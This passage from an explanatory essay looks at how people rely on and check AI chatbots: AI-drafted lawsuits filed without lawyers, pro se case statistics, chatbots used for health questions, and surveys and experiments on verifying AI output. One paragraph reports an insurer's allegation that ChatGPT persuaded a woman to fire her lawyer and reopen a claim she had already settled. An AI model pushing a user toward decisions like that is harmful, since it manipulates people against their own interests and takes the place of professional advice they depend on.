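The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did slightly worse. The difference in wins could easily be chance, since only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, but the difference in dismissals probably isn't. Neither difference shows that AI harmed these plaintiffs. Newcomers may lose more often anyway, and people whose cases are too weak to interest a lawyer may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. The flagged group also includes complaints written without AI, because some people write in this style on their own.

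The fairer comparison is with what the same people would have done without AI, and many might never have sued. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 afterwards. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which such plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. If that rate still held, the increase would mean about 90 more wins and 2,180 more losses a quarter. A plaintiff who loses may have paid the $405 filing fee and spent months on the case.

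Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases ended, even though the number of cases had grown by about half. This is mildly encouraging, because one might expect weaker cases from people who would once have given up. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets the data more favourably than Shah and Levy do, as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court and perhaps win.

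AI may also improve the filings. A judge quoted in The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* sees errors in AI-assisted filings, but can often follow their arguments better than those that litigants write alone. A clearer complaint could help someone with a good case that a judge would otherwise have struggled to understand.

Some litigants pay a lawyer a small fee to check what AI has drafted for them. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes online guides for people whose American green card or citizenship applications have stalled. The guides recommend having Microsoft Copilot draft a petition asking a court to make the agency act, then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. Someone who follows this advice relies on AI where she is weak, but the lawyer may catch errors she would miss.

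### Nobody else to ask

People without lawyers might use AI because they feel ignorant of the law or because they can't get a lawyer. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, favours the second explanation. She is not surprised that people depend on free or cheap AI tools in a country where most can't afford a lawyer.

American courts can waive the filing fee for people who declare that they can't pay it. Cohen-Sasson found no clear link between these waivers and AI-written complaints, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. So the new litigants aren't mainly the very poorest. But cost could still be the main reason, since many people can pay a $405 filing fee and still not afford a lawyer.

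The number of cases with lawyers fell by about 1,000 a quarter, while self-represented cases rose by about 2,300. Even if the whole decline came from people replacing lawyers with chatbots, it would account for less than half of the increase. Most of the decline probably has other causes. In one of the two categories Cohen-Sasson examined closely, it began before ChatGPT, and in the other, the number of cases with lawyers rose. So for most of the new litigants, the alternative to using AI was probably to write the complaint alone or not to sue.

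There are exceptions, such as a case described by Bloomberg Government in which an insurer suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. If the allegation is true, the chatbot replaced a professional, which is the most harmful situation in the earlier model.

Shah and Levy found growth in self-represented cases in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to set out what happened. They found essentially none in patent infringement and securities fraud, which require sustained expertise. People therefore don't seem to turn to AI most in the areas of law they would find hardest. This is only weak evidence against the first claim, because few people without lawyers have a patent to defend.

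Patients can more often reach a professional. Many people in the health survey mentioned earlier consulted a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. People who do this feel unsure, but they have someone else to ask.

Others would have searched the web. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar systems. Nineteen said that language models were replacing search engines for them. That change could make it harder for people to work out what is causing their symptoms, since participants in the Oxford trial who used their ordinary sources named relevant conditions more often than those who used chatbots.

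### What people say about checking

The same survey included the respondent who would never trust ChatGPT on important questions outside their own knowledge. They used language models "for all areas of my life" and relied on them heavily for everyday questions and shopping. They were more likely to check an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they were less able to judge it from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. Anyone who behaves this way relies on AI less where they are weak and checks it more there, so neither the first nor the third claim would be true of them.

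It is unclear how many people follow such a rule. In the survey, 38% said they always checked what the AI told them, 51% said they checked some of it and 11% said they never did. The participants came largely through a university's channels, and 82% already knew that language models invent things, so they were probably more careful than most users. The survey's report also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

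Some participants said they checked everything, but elsewhere admitted to relying uncritically on the AI's summaries. One person had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and began to doubt it only after seeing the survey's example of an invented answer.

According to the report, most failures to check were due to a lack of knowledge, as the third claim would predict. But only 3% of participants explained why they didn't check. One thought ChatGPT was reputable, and another assumed its information came from valid Google sources. Both remarks are about how the AI works, and a tax lawyer could misunderstand that as easily as her client could.

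People report checking much less when researchers ask about particular pieces of advice, as Yun and Bickmore did with health information, than when researchers ask about general habits. The two kinds of answer aren't directly comparable, though, because only the first describes what people did with information they had found.

Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment that directly observed whether students checked ChatGPT's work. The researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted the AI's mathematics. Others said they checked less because of the time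 limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines.
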